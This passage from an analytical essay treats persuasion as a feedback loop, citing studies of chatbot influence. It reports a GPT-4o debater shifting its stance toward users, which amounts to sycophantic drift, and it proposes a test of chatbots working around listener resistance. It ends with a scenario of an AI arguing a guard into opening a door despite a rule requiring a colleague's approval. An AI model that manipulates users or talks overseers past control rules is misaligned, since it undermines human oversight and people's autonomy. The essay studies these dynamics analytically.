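| Some books are sponsored (Salvi and colleagues) | 61.2% to 55.5%, not significant | more people identified the promoted books |

People can trust a persuader less and still be influenced by it. After researchers disclosed the heart-rate and pupil sensing, for example, the chatbot's ratings fell but its effect on opinions persisted. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which recognizing a chatbot's political bias gave people little protection against it. So neither the persuader nor the listener can conclude from the listener's suspicion that the arguments have stopped working.

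Suspicion can also take effect later. In Salvi and colleagues' study, people could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and at first 30 to 39 percent of each group kept the book. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books, including the group that had been warned.

### When the listener moves the persuader

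A listener who resists can also change the persuader. Unlike thermostats, human persuaders seem to lose confidence when their efforts fail. In *On Being Influenced While Trying to Persuade* (Prislin, Boyle and colleagues, 2011), 155 students played political candidates, each trying to win over three voters on ten issues. The voters were actors who agreed or disagreed according to a script, whatever the candidate said. Independent judges then rated the clarity and strength of the candidates' last arguments from 0 to 4. Candidates who had majority support throughout averaged 2.5, and those who never had it averaged 1.3. Candidates who lost their majority halfway through fell to 1.9, while those who gained one rose to 2.6. Candidates also fidgeted and stumbled over their words more when support fell.

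A second experiment gave similar results for written arguments, which other participants judged without seeing the candidates. The voters' reactions were scripted, so weak arguments can't have caused the rejection. In control terms, the replies changed the controller, so a listener who acts unimpressed may weaken a human persuader's next argument, even if the last one was good.

Pretending to agree can also be useful. Prislin and colleagues describe a 1992 study by Cialdini, Green and Rusch in which persuaders were more willing to accept a target's views on a new topic if that target had given in to them earlier.

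An AI may shift its position while trying to change a person's mind. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 Americans either debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o, which began with the opposite view, or read a fixed statement. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after talking to the standard chatbot and 0.75 after reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's stance changed by 1.19 points. The gap between person and chatbot shrank from about 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot changed its stance.

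The chatbot moved toward the participant, like a thermostat whose setting drifts toward the temperature of the room, so that the error disappears without any heating. Participants reported that the gap had closed by much less than it had. A version of the chatbot with personal information about the participant moved even further, by 1.48 points.

These chatbots had instructions to argue a position, but a developer who wanted a stubborn persuader could probably make one. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the experiment suggests that training an AI to please its users can work against using it to steer them, because a user's disagreement shifts the AI's position too.

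### Treating resistance as one more reading

A defender of the feedback view could reply that resistance is just more information. If the listener argues back, the persuader learns which objection to answer. If the listener complains about pressure, the persuader can ease off. In the conflict that got stuck at 45, a persuader who noticed the growing resistance could stop pushing and ask what the listener was worried about.

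Adapting to resistance works when the listener shows that resistance honestly and the persuader has something else to try. Most counter-arguing meets the first condition, because people usually object to the part of an argument they find weakest. Adapting works less well when the listener objects to the persuader's aim, since a better argument for the same aim doesn't remove that objection. Researchers could measure how much adaptation helps by repeating Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment and telling the chatbot, in a random half of the conversations, that the participant has read its instructions. If the chatbot regained much of the lost persuasion in those conversations, it would have found a way around the resistance.

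Feigned agreement is harder to detect, so the persuader needs replies that people would lose something by faking. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, analyzes conversations that combine cheap talk with messages in which misreporting leaves the sender worse off. In an invented example, a salesperson has convinced 40 of 100 customers, who all say yes, and another 30 say yes just to end the conversation. Only 57 percent of the yeses are sincere. The salesperson then asks for a small deposit, which 36 of the convinced customers and 3 of the pretenders pay, so 92 percent of those who pay are sincere. The salesperson would learn little more from a deposit that customers can easily get back than from their words, and a larger deposit would lose more of the sincere customers.

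The persuasion experiments provide little evidence of how well persuaders handle targets who lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. The rational bot in MindGames could also withhold information but not lie, and human persuaders still lost most of the hidden games against it. A target who lied about what they wanted would presumably have been harder to persuade.

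Even a perfect reading of the listener doesn't help an AI get past a rule the listener made in advance. Suppose a guard has agreed never to open a door for an AI without a colleague's written approval. The guard can listen to the AI's argument, find it convincing and honestly say so. The AI would be right to read this as agreement, but the door stays shut as long as the guard keeps to the rule.
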